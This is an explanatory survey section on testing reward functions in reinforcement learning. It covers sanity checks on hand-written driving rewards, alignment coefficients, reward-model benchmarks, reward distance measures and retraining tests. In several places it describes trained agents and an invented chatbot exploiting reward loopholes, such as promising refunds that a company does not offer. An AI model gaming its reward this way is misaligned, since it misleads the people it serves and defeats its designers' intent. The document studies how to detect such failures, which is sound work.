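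## Which checks can be run on a hand-written reward function?

Once a reward function is written down, anyone can test parts of it, often by hand and before an agent has trained on it. Knox and colleagues developed eight sanity checks and applied them to rewards from 19 publications on autonomous driving. They took every paper they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues and added some from driving journals and conferences. They worked out the full reward function for ten of the papers, usually by writing to the researchers.

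| Check | What to look for | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of acting, with no guarantee that they are harmless | Error |
| 2. Preference orderings | Two runs that people clearly rank one way and the returns rank the other way | Error |
| 3. Indifference points | A tolerance for risk that people would not accept | Error |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour in trained agents that earns extra reward | Error |
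| 5. Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but are not in the reward | Warning |
| 6. Redundant attributes | One outcome counted twice | Warning |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Changes to the reward that were meant to improve an agent's learning | Warning |
| 8. Incomplete description | No stated discount factor, step length or ending conditions | Warning |

### Rewards for a way of driving

The first check is whether the function follows the standard textbook rule of rewarding the outcomes the designers want, not the behaviour they think will lead to them. A bonus for staying near the centre of the lane breaks this rule, because a good driver sometimes leaves the centre to give a pedestrian more room. Such a bonus is a form of reward shaping, and it passes the check only if the designers have a good argument that it is harmless, for example that it is potential-based.

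Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 publications, and arguably in two more. Some rewarded overtaking, while others penalised changing lanes, steering away from straight ahead or having the turn signal on. Eight of the 13 were among the ten papers they studied closely, and none of these eight separated the shaping terms from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe. One did report that its reward kept the racing cars in the middle of the track, so they missed the best line.

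A penalty for fuel use can also discourage a driver from accelerating out of danger, but it is not shaping, because fuel costs money. If the penalty is weighted correctly, avoiding a collision easily outweighs it. The right weight for a lane-centring bonus is zero, because nobody wants a centred car for its own sake.

Telling the two apart takes judgement. One paper's reward function favoured driving in the right-hand lane when it was free, which is the law in some American states but not in others.

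### A crash and a parked car

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Hardly anyone would choose the crash. The researchers could estimate both returns for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return.

The reward published with CARLA, an open driving simulator, adds 1 for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 times the collision damage. Knox and colleagues list that damage as a number between 0 and 1. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashes halfway therefore earns about 500, while a parked car earns 0.

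Another of the seven rewards subtracts 0.1 every tenth of a second to encourage the car to hurry. It also subtracts 10 for a collision, which ends the run. Waiting ten seconds behind an obstacle therefore reduces the total reward as much as driving into it, and waiting longer reduces it more. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) repeat this warning in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* and trace the problem to the way designers add up progress and safety.

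A comparison can also show that a reward function gives equal scores to two behaviors when people prefer one of them. Suppose the reward is the share of the route that a taxi covers. One taxi always stops halfway, and another completes half its trips and never starts the others. Both average 0.5, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second.

### How many crashes are acceptable?

The third check adds a successful trip to the comparison. If a proportion p of trips succeed and the rest end in a crash, a reward function is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

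G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Suppose a successful trip scores 100, staying parked scores 0 and a crash halfway scores −100. If p is the probability of a successful trip, driving and staying parked have the same expected score when 100p − 100(1 − p) = 0. This gives p = 0.5, or one crash for every successful trip. On a 10 km route, the car covers 10 km on the successful trip and 5 km before the crash, so driving and staying parked score equally at one crash every 15 km. A car that crashes once every 20 km therefore ranks above a parked one.

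For a route of length L, the general formula is

km per collision = L × ([G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(parked)] + 0.5)

The unit of reward and any constant added to all three returns cancel in the formula, so indifference points, unlike raw returns, can be compared across papers. The formula also shows how large a realistic penalty has to be. A crash would have to score about −1,000,000 for the invented reward's indifference point to be 100,000 km per collision.

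One of the two rewards that passed the second check was for crossing road junctions. It gives 1 for success, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. A car that never moves loses 1 by the 20-second time limit. Ignoring the time penalty on attempted crossings, a car that averages 4.5 successful crossings per crash scores the same as one that never moves. Where the view was blocked, the limit was 60 seconds, so a car that never moved lost 3 and the break-even ratio was only 1.75. At the junctions where a driver can see less, a car can therefore crash more often and still score better than one that never moves.

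Knox and colleagues compared the indifference points with American drivers' rates of police-reported collisions. As a very low standard, they used the rate for 16- and 17-year-olds multiplied by 37, an estimate of the effect of being legally drunk. Driving at this rate scores higher than leaving the car parked under all nine reward functions. Even under the strictest, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as this would still score higher than the parked car. Seven of the nine ranked the crash itself above the parked car, so they favor driving at any collision rate.

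The standard is rough because police records leave out many minor collisions that a simulator may count. One of the nine rewards was also for a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge by the standards of real roads. But these two problems hardly explain a factor of 2,000.

Designers may object that a heavy crash penalty stops an agent from learning to drive. In the invented example, an agent that still crashes on 60 per cent of its trips averages 40 − 60 = −20 by driving, so it does better to stay parked and may never improve. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but argue that designers should address it in training rather than change the definition of the task. Designers can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. With a penalty of 50, the same agent averages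 40 − 30 = 10, so it keeps practising. The evaluation uses the full penalty throughout, because a collision does not become less harmful as the car gets worse at avoiding it. Temporarily reducing the penalty is a form of shaping, but it does not change the true ranking of policies because the full penalty is back in place by the end of training. This approach has yet to be demonstrated for driving, which the paper lists as future work.

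One proposal for setting the acceptable level of risk is to express the whole reward in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a successful trip is worth $20 and only deaths count against it, the reward breaks even at 580,000 successful trips per fatal crash. Designers would still have to put a dollar value on a frightening ride or a broken traffic law.

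### Loopholes and warnings

The fourth check needs a trained agent. When the agent does something undesirable, the evaluator estimates the return of that run and of the same run changed just enough to remove the bad behaviour. If the original run has the higher return, the reward encourages the behaviour. Abouelazm and colleagues describe one way such loopholes can arise. If the reward measures progress by speed or distance travelled, a car earns reward even while driving away from its destination. Knox and colleagues saw no blatant loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because the designers had found them by trial and error and adjusted the reward to remove them, but subtle ones could easily have remained.

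The other four checks produce warnings because what they flag is not a problem in every case. Abouelazm and colleagues cite nine publications whose rewards leave out comfort, an omission that would matter little for a van without passengers. They also object to the simplest collision penalty, a fixed number, because a scrape at low speed gets the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. One reward they cite avoids this by increasing the penalty with the square of the car's speed.

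Redundancy is hard to remove when reward terms overlap only partly. For example, a penalty for collisions and another for repair costs both count damage to the car itself, but the first also covers injuries and the second also covers wear, so deleting either would leave a gap. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to other objects, and damage to the car, and then dropping the last part.

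The seventh check concerns designing the reward by trial and error. Booth and colleagues measured how this affects comparisons. Knox and colleagues consider it legitimate in two cases, when designers tune only a separate shaping reward and when watching an agent changes their view of what the task is.

Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, ending conditions and step length. Without these details, readers can't apply the other checks. For example, a penalty of 0.1 per step comes to 1 per second if a step lasts 0.1 seconds, but only 0.25 per second if it lasts 0.4 seconds. That difference could determine whether waiting scores worse than crashing.

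### Scoring a reward against a person's ranking

A reversed pair proves that a reward is wrong without measuring how wrong it is. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a score for the degree of agreement, the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person ranks a set of runs, or compares some pairs of them, and the evaluator ranks the same runs by return. The coefficient is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

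coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for full agreement and −1 for complete reversal. This measure does not require a correct reward as a reference, unlike measures that compare two reward functions.

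In the paper's driving example, a successful trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A fourth option, a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of a crash, returns 4 on average. The order by return is therefore success, gamble, parked, crash. A person would probably rank parking above the gamble. The two rankings would then agree on five of the six pairs, so the coefficient would be (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

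The one reversed pair makes the same comparison as the indifference test. The reward function's indifference point is five successes per crash, and the gamble offers nine, so the function ranks the gamble higher. The coefficient gives this pair the same weight as any other, even though the pair determines whether the car should be on the road at all. Evaluators should therefore publish the reversed pairs along with the coefficient.

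Multiplying the reward by a positive number leaves the coefficient unchanged. Potential-based shaping also leaves it unchanged if the runs in each pair start in the same state or draw their starting states from the same distribution. Otherwise, shaping adds different constants to the two returns and can reverse their order.

People can rank only a few runs, so Muslimani and colleagues tested how closely scores from a small set match those from a large one. They scored 54 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, the gridworld with food and water, on 1,200 runs and on smaller samples. With 12 runs, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.83, which means that about one pair of reward functions in twelve was ranked in a different order. With 25 runs, it averaged 0.93. The runs also have to be varied, because errors in one part of the environment can't be detected with runs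 from another. The researchers took runs from partly trained agents, four each from the low, middle and high ranges of the task metric.

Eleven practitioners then chose between pairs of reward functions for this gridworld, with an expert's ranking of 12 runs as a guide. When they saw only the rewards and the ranking, they chose the one that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time. This rose to 93 per cent when they also saw the coefficient, and to 95 per cent when a plot of the two rankings was added. The average workload they reported, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficient and 1.83 with the plot as well.

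The test conditions were favourable. The "expert" ranking came from the task metric, so it contained no human mistakes, and the same metric decided which choices were right. Most pairs also differed sharply. In 11 of the 12, agents trained on the worse reward spent fewer than two of the 200 steps without hunger, compared with about 30 to 52 steps for agents trained on the better one. The study shows that people make good use of an accurate score, but not that real experts' rankings produce one.

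A later study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used human judgements and a harder task. Eleven practitioners set the eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must touch down on a pad. One of the researchers acted as the expert and compared 148 pairs of video clips, 15 of which the participants saw. All participants could see the clips' returns under their current weights, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on these six people's final rewards landed on the pad in 63 per cent of runs, compared with 20 per cent for the other five.

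The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups were very small. One group's mean of 0.20 and standard error of 0.20 are what five people would produce if one person's reward always worked and the other four never did. One more success in that group would have doubled its mean. The coefficient also saved little work, since participants who had it changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those who didn't.

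Both studies need recorded runs, which may be expensive or dangerous to collect. EARS, the method in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026), uses imagined runs instead. Language models first propose a few measurable features, such as the number of critically ill patients and the strictness of a lockdown. EARS then generates hypothetical totals for these features, collects judgments about which of two sets of totals is better, and fits weights to those judgments. It selects the pairs on which the remaining candidate reward functions disagree most.

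They used the coefficient to compare EARS with the simpler method of asking a language model to write the reward. In a diabetes simulation where the intended reward put health risks first, rewards written from a realistic description averaged 0.27, and EARS with the same description averaged 0.85. A much more detailed description did not help the simpler method, which averaged 0.21. But when the intended reward put the cost of treatment first, the simpler method reached 0.79 with the realistic description, close to the 0.89 of EARS. Each figure averages only three repetitions, and the 0.27 has a standard error of 0.29. Still, a reward that a language model writes from a careful description can be badly wrong, and the coefficient can reveal this before anyone trains an agent.

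EARS has not yet been tested with human judges. A language model or the intended reward supplied the answers, and it is not yet known whether people can compare totals that may be physically impossible. The 500 runs used for each coefficient came from agents training on the intended reward, so they may not include the behaviour that an agent would learn from a faulty one.

### Searching for revealing environments

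In most of these checks, someone has to think of the revealing case. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, built a program that proposes environments in which the current reward is likely to fail. The designer first writes a reward that works in a few environments. As in inverse reward design, the program treats it as evidence about the intended reward and keeps a sample of plausible alternatives. It then scores each possible new environment by how much the designer's next answer should reduce the uncertainty:

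expected gain = H(w) − E[H(w | the designer's next reward)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and w is the vector of weights in the intended reward. In the earlier lava example, two rewards for lava were equally likely, so the uncertainty was one bit. Another map without lava has an expected gain of zero. On a map where the shortest route crosses lava, the two rewards lead to different routes, so the designer's answer, if reliable, identifies the intended reward and the gain is one bit. The program shows her the map with lava, and she revises the reward if the robot takes the wrong route.

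He and Dragan tested the method on a simplified task in which a car must merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and obstacles. With both simulated designers and robotics experts, the method uncovered more difficult scenarios and sped up the design process. Unlike many programs that search for failures, it doesn't need a list of forbidden events such as collisions.

The method needs a simulator or a learned model of the world, and a set of environments broad enough to include those the car will encounter in use. It also assumes that one reward function gives the right behaviour everywhere. Its uncertainty covers only the features already in the reward. Designers can add features later, but without a feature for blocked pavements, nothing would lead the program to propose a street with a wheelchair user.

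### Rewards that pass

Ordering pairs correctly can't confirm a reward, however many pairs there are, but a single reversed pair can refute it if people are sure of that pair. For example, if an expert says only that delivery robot A is better than B and C, collision penalties of 3 and 19 both have a coefficient of 1, although they rank B and C differently. Muslimani and colleagues prove a general version of this for a method that fits a reward to comparisons. In the limiting case, if the judgements contain no errors and at least one reward fits them all, the best solutions are exactly the rewards that order every judged pair correctly. There may be many such rewards, and they may differ on every pair that wasn't judged.

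A pass means even less if the designer has tuned the reward on the same pairs. The Lunar Lander practitioners changed their weights dozens of times while watching the coefficient, so some of their final agreement may come from choosing weights that happened to score well on those pairs. A fairer test would use pairs the designer has not seen.

People may also rank the pairs differently. Knox and colleagues chose the crash and the parked car because almost everyone ranks them the same way, but such clear cases test only for gross errors. Someone in a hurry might accept the gamble with a 10 per cent chance of a crash. The reward in the driving example would then have a coefficient of 1 for her and 0.67 for the cautious person, and no reward could score 1 for both. An average of 0.83 would hide what they disagree about. Muslimani and colleagues leave reconciling several experts' rankings to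 future work, but an evaluator can already publish a separate coefficient for each person and list the pairs they rank differently.

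## How can a learned reward be tested against the intended one?

A person can read a hand-written reward function and notice that it leaves out collisions. A learned reward is usually a neural network with millions of weights, and reading them doesn't reveal such omissions. Researchers can instead count how often the learned reward agrees with judgements held out of its training data, compute its distance from the intended reward, or train a new agent on it and measure how well that agent does the intended task.

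### Low error and a bad policy

The easiest test is to measure the learned reward's accuracy, which is the share of pairs of answers (or runs) that it puts in the same order as the intended reward does. A reward with high accuracy can still cause harm, because training can push the policy toward the few cases where the reward is wrong.

Suppose a company trains a chatbot to answer customers. In its data, almost exactly half the answers are helpful, with an intended reward of 1, and half are unhelpful, with an intended reward of 0. One answer in 10,000 promises a refund that the company doesn't offer, and gets an intended reward of 0 but a learned reward of 2. The learned reward is correct for all other answers, so its average error is 0.0002 and it orders at least 99.98 per cent of random pairs correctly. Yet a chatbot that maximises the learned reward promises everyone a refund, so its intended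 return is 0, the lowest possible.

An even lower average error would rule this out. If every action in every state makes up at least a share q of the data, an average error of ε cannot hide an error larger than ε/q in any one place. Adding up the worst case over a whole run gives

regret ≤ 2ε / (q × (1 − γ))

The factor of 2 is there because the learned reward can be too high for the policy that training picks and too low for the best one. Here q is 1/10,000, and γ is 0 because each conversation is a single step. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.1, the company would need an average error of 0.000005, one-fortieth of its current error.

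Fluri and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low enough expected error in the learned reward guarantees low regret. They also proved that for any fixed error, there are realistic data distributions under which the optimised policy can still have high regret. The guarantee is of little practical use for language models, which can produce so many different answers that most have almost no chance of appearing in the data. The expected error would have to be practically zero for the guarantee to apply.

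Fluri and colleagues found that similar problems persist when training includes a KL penalty. If the penalty has weight λ, the best policy for the learned reward R̂ is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(R̂(y)/λ)

where π₀(y) is the probability that the starting policy gives answer y. If the starting chatbot answers as in the data and λ is 0.2, the trained one promises a refund in about 3 per cent of its answers, so the penalty prevents most of the damage. But if the learned reward for that promise is 3.6 instead of 2, the share rises to about 99 per cent, while the average error is still only 0.00036. The rarer an answer is, the higher its score must be to overcome the penalty, but the required score grows only with the logarithm of the rarity. The answer's weight in the average error falls much faster. For any fixed penalty, a sufficiently rare answer can therefore ruin the policy without showing up in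 the average error.

It also matters whose answers the test uses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during training the reward model scores only the current policy's answers to the training prompts. Accuracy on other prompts or other models' answers may therefore be misleading. In the invented example, the company would find the error quickly if it asked people to compare the trained chatbot's answers with some of the old ones.

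### Do benchmark scores predict the trained policy?

Several benchmarks measure the accuracy of reward models for language models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark built from two substitutes for the intended reward. The first is 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous language models. The second is 2,555 prompts from tests with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming problems, each with 32 answers from the same model.

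The 32 answers can be used to test how reward models hold up under optimisation, as well as their accuracy. Frick and colleagues had each reward model pick the best of K answers and plotted how often its pick was correct as K rose to 32. On a set of programming problems, many reward models picked correctly less often as K grew, a sign of overoptimisation. They also trained language models with selected reward models and had people vote on the results. They report that for the top reward models, scores on RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark, correlated negatively with the quality of the trained models.

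*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compares reward models' benchmark scores with their performance in two uses. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25 per cent. In the first use, 113 reward models each chose the best of 16 answers from a small language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT. A reward model's benchmark score correlated strongly (0.87) with the average score of its chosen answers on seven standard tests.

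They then used each of 17 reward models, six of which appear in the table, to train the same language model with PPO. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine standard tests. The Tulu models are Llama models with further training. Tulu is also the name of one of the two preference datasets, and the other is called Skywork.

| Reward model built from | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
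|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, both data sets | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu, both data sets | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu, Skywork data only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu, Tulu data only | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu, Tulu data only, three passes | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu, deliberately reversed preferences | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best at choosing among 16 answers, but training a language model on it with PPO barely improved the language model. Across all 17 reward models, the rank correlation of benchmark score is about 0.79 with the best-of-16 result and −0.04 with the PPO result. The second figure depends on which reward models the researchers selected, so it is not an estimate for reward models in general. But it shows that a developer who picked the reward model with the highest score could get poor results from training.

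Malik and colleagues attribute most of the failures to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy. Results were much worse when the reward model was built from a different line of language models than the policy, or trained on different prompts. A weaker KL penalty did not close the gap, and scores on RewardBench, RM-Bench and Preference Proxy Evaluations predicted the results no better. The nine well-matched reward models that scored about 50 or more all gave PPO results between 59.5 and 60.7. The benchmark could identify very bad reward models but not rank the good ones. This agrees with *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which notes that a good policy often doesn't require a perfectly accurate reward model.

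The experiment may make PPO look safer than it is, because the researchers report the best checkpoint from each training run, so the table omits any later deterioration in the language model. The best-of-16 result also depends on using a fairly weak language model. With stronger ones, too many of the 16 answers were correct for the reward model's choice among them to reveal much about its quality.

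Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. According to Malik and colleagues, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* found that the variance of a reward model's scores for a policy's answers affects training too. Suppose one reward model scores the better of two answers 0.51 and the worse 0.49, and another scores them 0.9 and 0.1. The two models are equally accurate, but if the answers start out equally likely and λ is 0.2, the best policy gives the better answer about 52 per cent of the time under the first and 98 per cent under the second.

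*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the difference between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy the "proxy gap". It claims to correlate significantly better with both best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks do. It also says that earlier checks often relied on a language model's general judgements, without criteria tailored to the task. If so, studies may disagree partly over how to measure the trained policy.

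### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A distance measure compares the learned and intended reward functions directly. It should ignore differences that don't affect how the rewards rank policies, such as positive scaling and potential shaping, so the calculation has to remove these differences first.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed the first such method, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It begins by standardising each reward:

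C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

E is the average over states S and S′ and actions A, each drawn independently. The three added terms cancel potential shaping. In the earlier parcel example, γ is 0.9 and carrying a parcel has a potential of 2, so picking one up earns 1.8 from shaping. If the robot carries a parcel in half the sampled states, the three terms contribute −0.99, −0.9 and 0.09, which add up to −1.8 and cancel the shaping reward.

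EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of steps and converts it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Correlation ignores scale, so the rewards don't need to be normalised separately.

Because EPIC draws S′ independently of the current state, it asks for the reward of impossible steps. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward has never encountered such a step, so its value there is arbitrary. Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the environment to draw next states that could really follow:

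C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

S′ now follows from s, and S″ from s′. DARD then measures the distance in the same way as EPIC.

Wulfe and colleagues compared two learned rewards in Reacher, a task with a simulated robot arm. Agents scored 82.3 when trained on a reward fitted to numerical labels and 32.8 when trained on one fitted to preferences. EPIC nevertheless placed the preference-based reward slightly closer to the intended one (0.165 against 0.182, with steps from a random policy). DARD ranked the two correctly, with distances of 0.050 for the label-based reward and 0.064 for the preference-based one, but the small difference between these distances gave little indication of how much performance would differ. Wulfe and colleagues warn against using DARD where all nearby steps have similar rewards, as in robot control with very short time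 steps, because noise in the learned reward then dominates.

Skalse and colleagues found further faults in DARD. The last term in its formula can still involve impossible steps, because S″ follows from s′ and not from S′. Nor do EPIC and DARD remove redistribution over next states, so in general they treat a penalty of 5 per collision and an equivalent penalty of 0.5 per crossing as different rewards. Skalse and colleagues' own family of distances, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), removes both shaping and redistribution. One version standardises a reward by

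c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

Here S′ is a possible next state, and V(s) is the expected return from state s under some fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random. STARC then divides the result by its size, n, and measures how far apart the two normalised rewards are:

d(R₁, R₂) = m(c(R₁)/n(c(R₁)), c(R₂)/n(c(R₂)))

For both n and m one can use ordinary straight-line length. (A reward that is zero everywhere after standardising stays zero.)

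The choice among delivery robots A, B and C is a small example. If we treat each day as a single decision, standardising just subtracts the average of the three rewards.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty 1 | 9.8 | 11 | 6 |
| Standardised | 0.87 | 2.07 | −2.93 |
| Normalised | 0.23 | 0.56 | −0.79 |
| Collision penalty 9 | 8.2 | 3 | 6 |
| Standardised | 2.47 | −2.73 | 0.27 |
| Normalised | 0.67 | −0.74 | 0.07 |

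The distance between the two normalised rows is about 1.62, where 2 would mean exact opposites. The distance between penalties of 1 and 2 is only 0.14. Those two penalties rank the three robots identically, but the distance is above zero because they rank some random choices between robots differently.

### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits regret. Let R₁ be the intended reward and R₂ the learned one, and let π₁ and π₂ be the best policies for each. Then

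J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ 16 × K × ‖R₁‖ × D / (1 − γ)

‖R₁‖ measures the size of the intended rewards. K is large enough that neither policy, at any time, makes any step more than K times as often as it occurs in the sample used to compute the distance.

The limit can be very loose. Suppose every intended reward is 1 or −1, so that ‖R₁‖ is 1, γ is 0.95 and the distance is 0.01. In the best case, K is 1 and the regret is at most 3.2. With a uniform sample in an environment of 32 states and 4 actions, K could be as high as 4,096, which puts the limit at about 13,100. That limit is uninformative because no two returns can differ by more than 40 here.

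STARC's bound uses a different yardstick. For any two policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

The constant U does not depend on the two rewards. The bound covers every change of policy that does not lower the return under the learned reward, whereas Gleave and colleagues considered only optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues extended EPIC's bound to other policies, but it still measures regret relative to the size of the rewards. They argue that regret should be measured relative to the range of attainable returns. A loss of 1 point is trivial if returns run from 0 to 1,000, but it is the whole range if they run from 0 to 1, and the rewards can be large in both cases. They proved that EPIC has no bound relative to this range. Nobody had proved any regret bound for DARD when they wrote.

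STARC also has a lower bound of the same form: for some pair of policies that the learned reward orders wrongly or ties, regret is at least a constant times the range times the distance. A small STARC distance is therefore necessary as well as sufficient for low worst-case regret. EPIC has no such lower bound, because it can assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically.

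EPIC has the advantage that its bound holds even if the environment changes. Gleave and colleagues give two gridworld rewards that have the same best policy when every move succeeds but different best policies when the agent may slip. The EPIC distance between these rewards is 0.27. A STARC distance applies to one environment, so an evaluator who expects different conditions in deployment has to recompute it for those conditions.

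### Distances in experiments

Skalse and colleagues tested how well 223 measures predicted regret. They generated small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, compared 49,152 pairs of random rewards, and counted regret only for optimal policies. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the version of STARC described above.

How size and distance are measured can matter far more than which of these three methods is used. Using sums of absolute values raised STARC's correlation only slightly, to 0.873, but using the largest single value (weighted when measuring size) lowered the correlation for EPIC's standardisation from 0.778 to 0.052. Random rewards in random environments may also have little in common with rewards that algorithms learn from people, so a correlation of 0.856 may not hold for learned rewards.

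In larger environments, evaluators have to use samples to estimate the distance between rewards. Skalse and colleagues did this in Reacher for four rewards, comparing each with the intended one. The first column of figures shows the values implied by the definition. Skalse and colleagues expected the random reward to be unrelated to the intended one and gave no exact value for the second target.

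| Reward | Expected distance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Intended reward with potential shaping | 0 | 0.90 |
| Second, less important target added | Small | 1.26 |
| Random | About 1.41 | 1.38 |
| Opposite of the intended reward | 2 | 1.71 |

The estimates rank the rewards correctly, but the estimated distance between the intended reward and a perfect copy of it is 0.9. Skalse and colleagues think the estimates are too large because the calculation sums absolute values, so all noise counts as positive. This can't fully explain the errors, because the estimate for the opposite reward is too small. Noise in both standardised rewards would make any pair look less related than it is, which fits all the exact values in the table. An evaluator who got 0.9 for a learned reward would need a baseline to tell whether it was nearly perfect or seriously wrong. Estimating the distance from the intended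 reward to a shaped copy of itself provides one.

A distance also misses errors in states that the sample leaves out. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage to show this in a maze. It equals the intended reward except near one state away from the goal, where it is higher than at the goal. On steps from a random policy, Mirage's EPIC distance from the intended reward was 0.017, smaller than the 0.036 of a learned reward that trained good agents. On steps from an expert, it was almost zero. But agents trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.19 for agents trained on the intended reward. When the sample mixed steps from the random policy and the expert, the distance rose to 0.397, because the expert often got past the maze's wall and the random policy then strayed from the goal. Someone evaluating an unfamiliar learned reward would not know where to look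 for such errors, so the only protection is a sample with broad coverage.

### Training a new agent

The most direct test is to freeze the learned reward, train a new agent on it from scratch, and judge that agent by the intended reward. Researchers often judge only the original agent, which trained while the reward was still changing. Gleave and colleagues found that this can hide a bad reward. They used a method called AIRL to learn two rewards from demonstrations in the same maze. The agents that trained alongside the rewards had returns of −5.43 and −5.05, about as good as agents trained on the intended reward. New agents trained on the finished rewards had returns of −27.3 and −30.7.

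McKinney, Krueger and colleagues studied such failures for rewards learned from preferences in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023). In HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, they kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of preference collection, for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps. They learned ten rewards at each setting and trained five new agents on each reward. With more training, the original agents performed better but the new agents performed worse.

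This is probably because a well-trained robot mostly produces good running, so nearly all the comparisons are between two good clips. The reward model then learns little about how bad running differs from mediocre running, a distinction that a robot training from scratch needs in order to improve. The low-budget data covered the whole range from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and they found no significant effect of training time in their small gridworlds.

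One of those gridworlds has two rooms joined by a doorway, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inside room. The original agents rarely went outside, so the data hardly constrained the reward there, and the neural network sometimes gave outside states a very high value. New agents trained on a single network did much better than the originals in some runs, but in almost as many they did much worse, with returns near zero. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original, probably because the networks rarely had the same errors. The original agents performed about the same with one network or five, so testing only them would have revealed no difference.

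McKinney and colleagues mention that Ibarz and colleagues briefly reported similar failures in Atari games in 2018. The PPO runs in *RewardBench 2* are the closest later equivalent for language models, since each trained a fresh copy of the same model on a frozen reward. In those runs, too, some rewards that worked well in another use failed to train a new policy.

Retraining can also make a good reward look bad if it is hard to learn from. In another experiment by Wulfe and colleagues, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. Agents trained on the intended reward averaged 9.61, compared with 12.0 for those trained on a potential-shaped version of it and 10.8 for those trained on a reward learned from preferences. Retraining alone would have ranked the intended reward last of the six tested. Training with more than one algorithm, and including the intended reward as a comparison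 where possible, makes this mistake easier to spot.

Training an agent on a learned reward and checking its behavior can also fail to reveal that the reward is wrong. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that prefers A to C and C to B. An agent trained on this reward goes to A and passes the test. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least. Retraining in several variants of the environment, some with the best outcome removed, could reveal this error. But each variant requires another training run, and even one run is expensive for large language models.

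### Without the intended reward

All these tests need the intended reward or a substitute for it. Gleave, McKinney, Wulfe and their colleagues had the intended reward because they chose it themselves. They used it to generate simulated human judgements, hid it from the learning algorithm, and then used it to evaluate the result. Outside such experiments, there would be no reason to learn a reward that somebody could already compute.

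The tests require different amounts of information about the intended reward. Computing a distance requires a numerical reward for each step, which people can rarely supply. Measuring accuracy requires only comparisons, and retraining requires only a judgement of the finished agent's behaviour. The language-model benchmarks get their comparisons from votes or from checkable answers. Votes record what voters liked, including mistakes they failed to notice. Checkable answers avoid that problem but cover only tasks with a right answer. Malik and colleagues deliberately left some disputed kinds of request out of their safety questions, so their benchmark provides the weakest evidence where people disagree about what a model should do.

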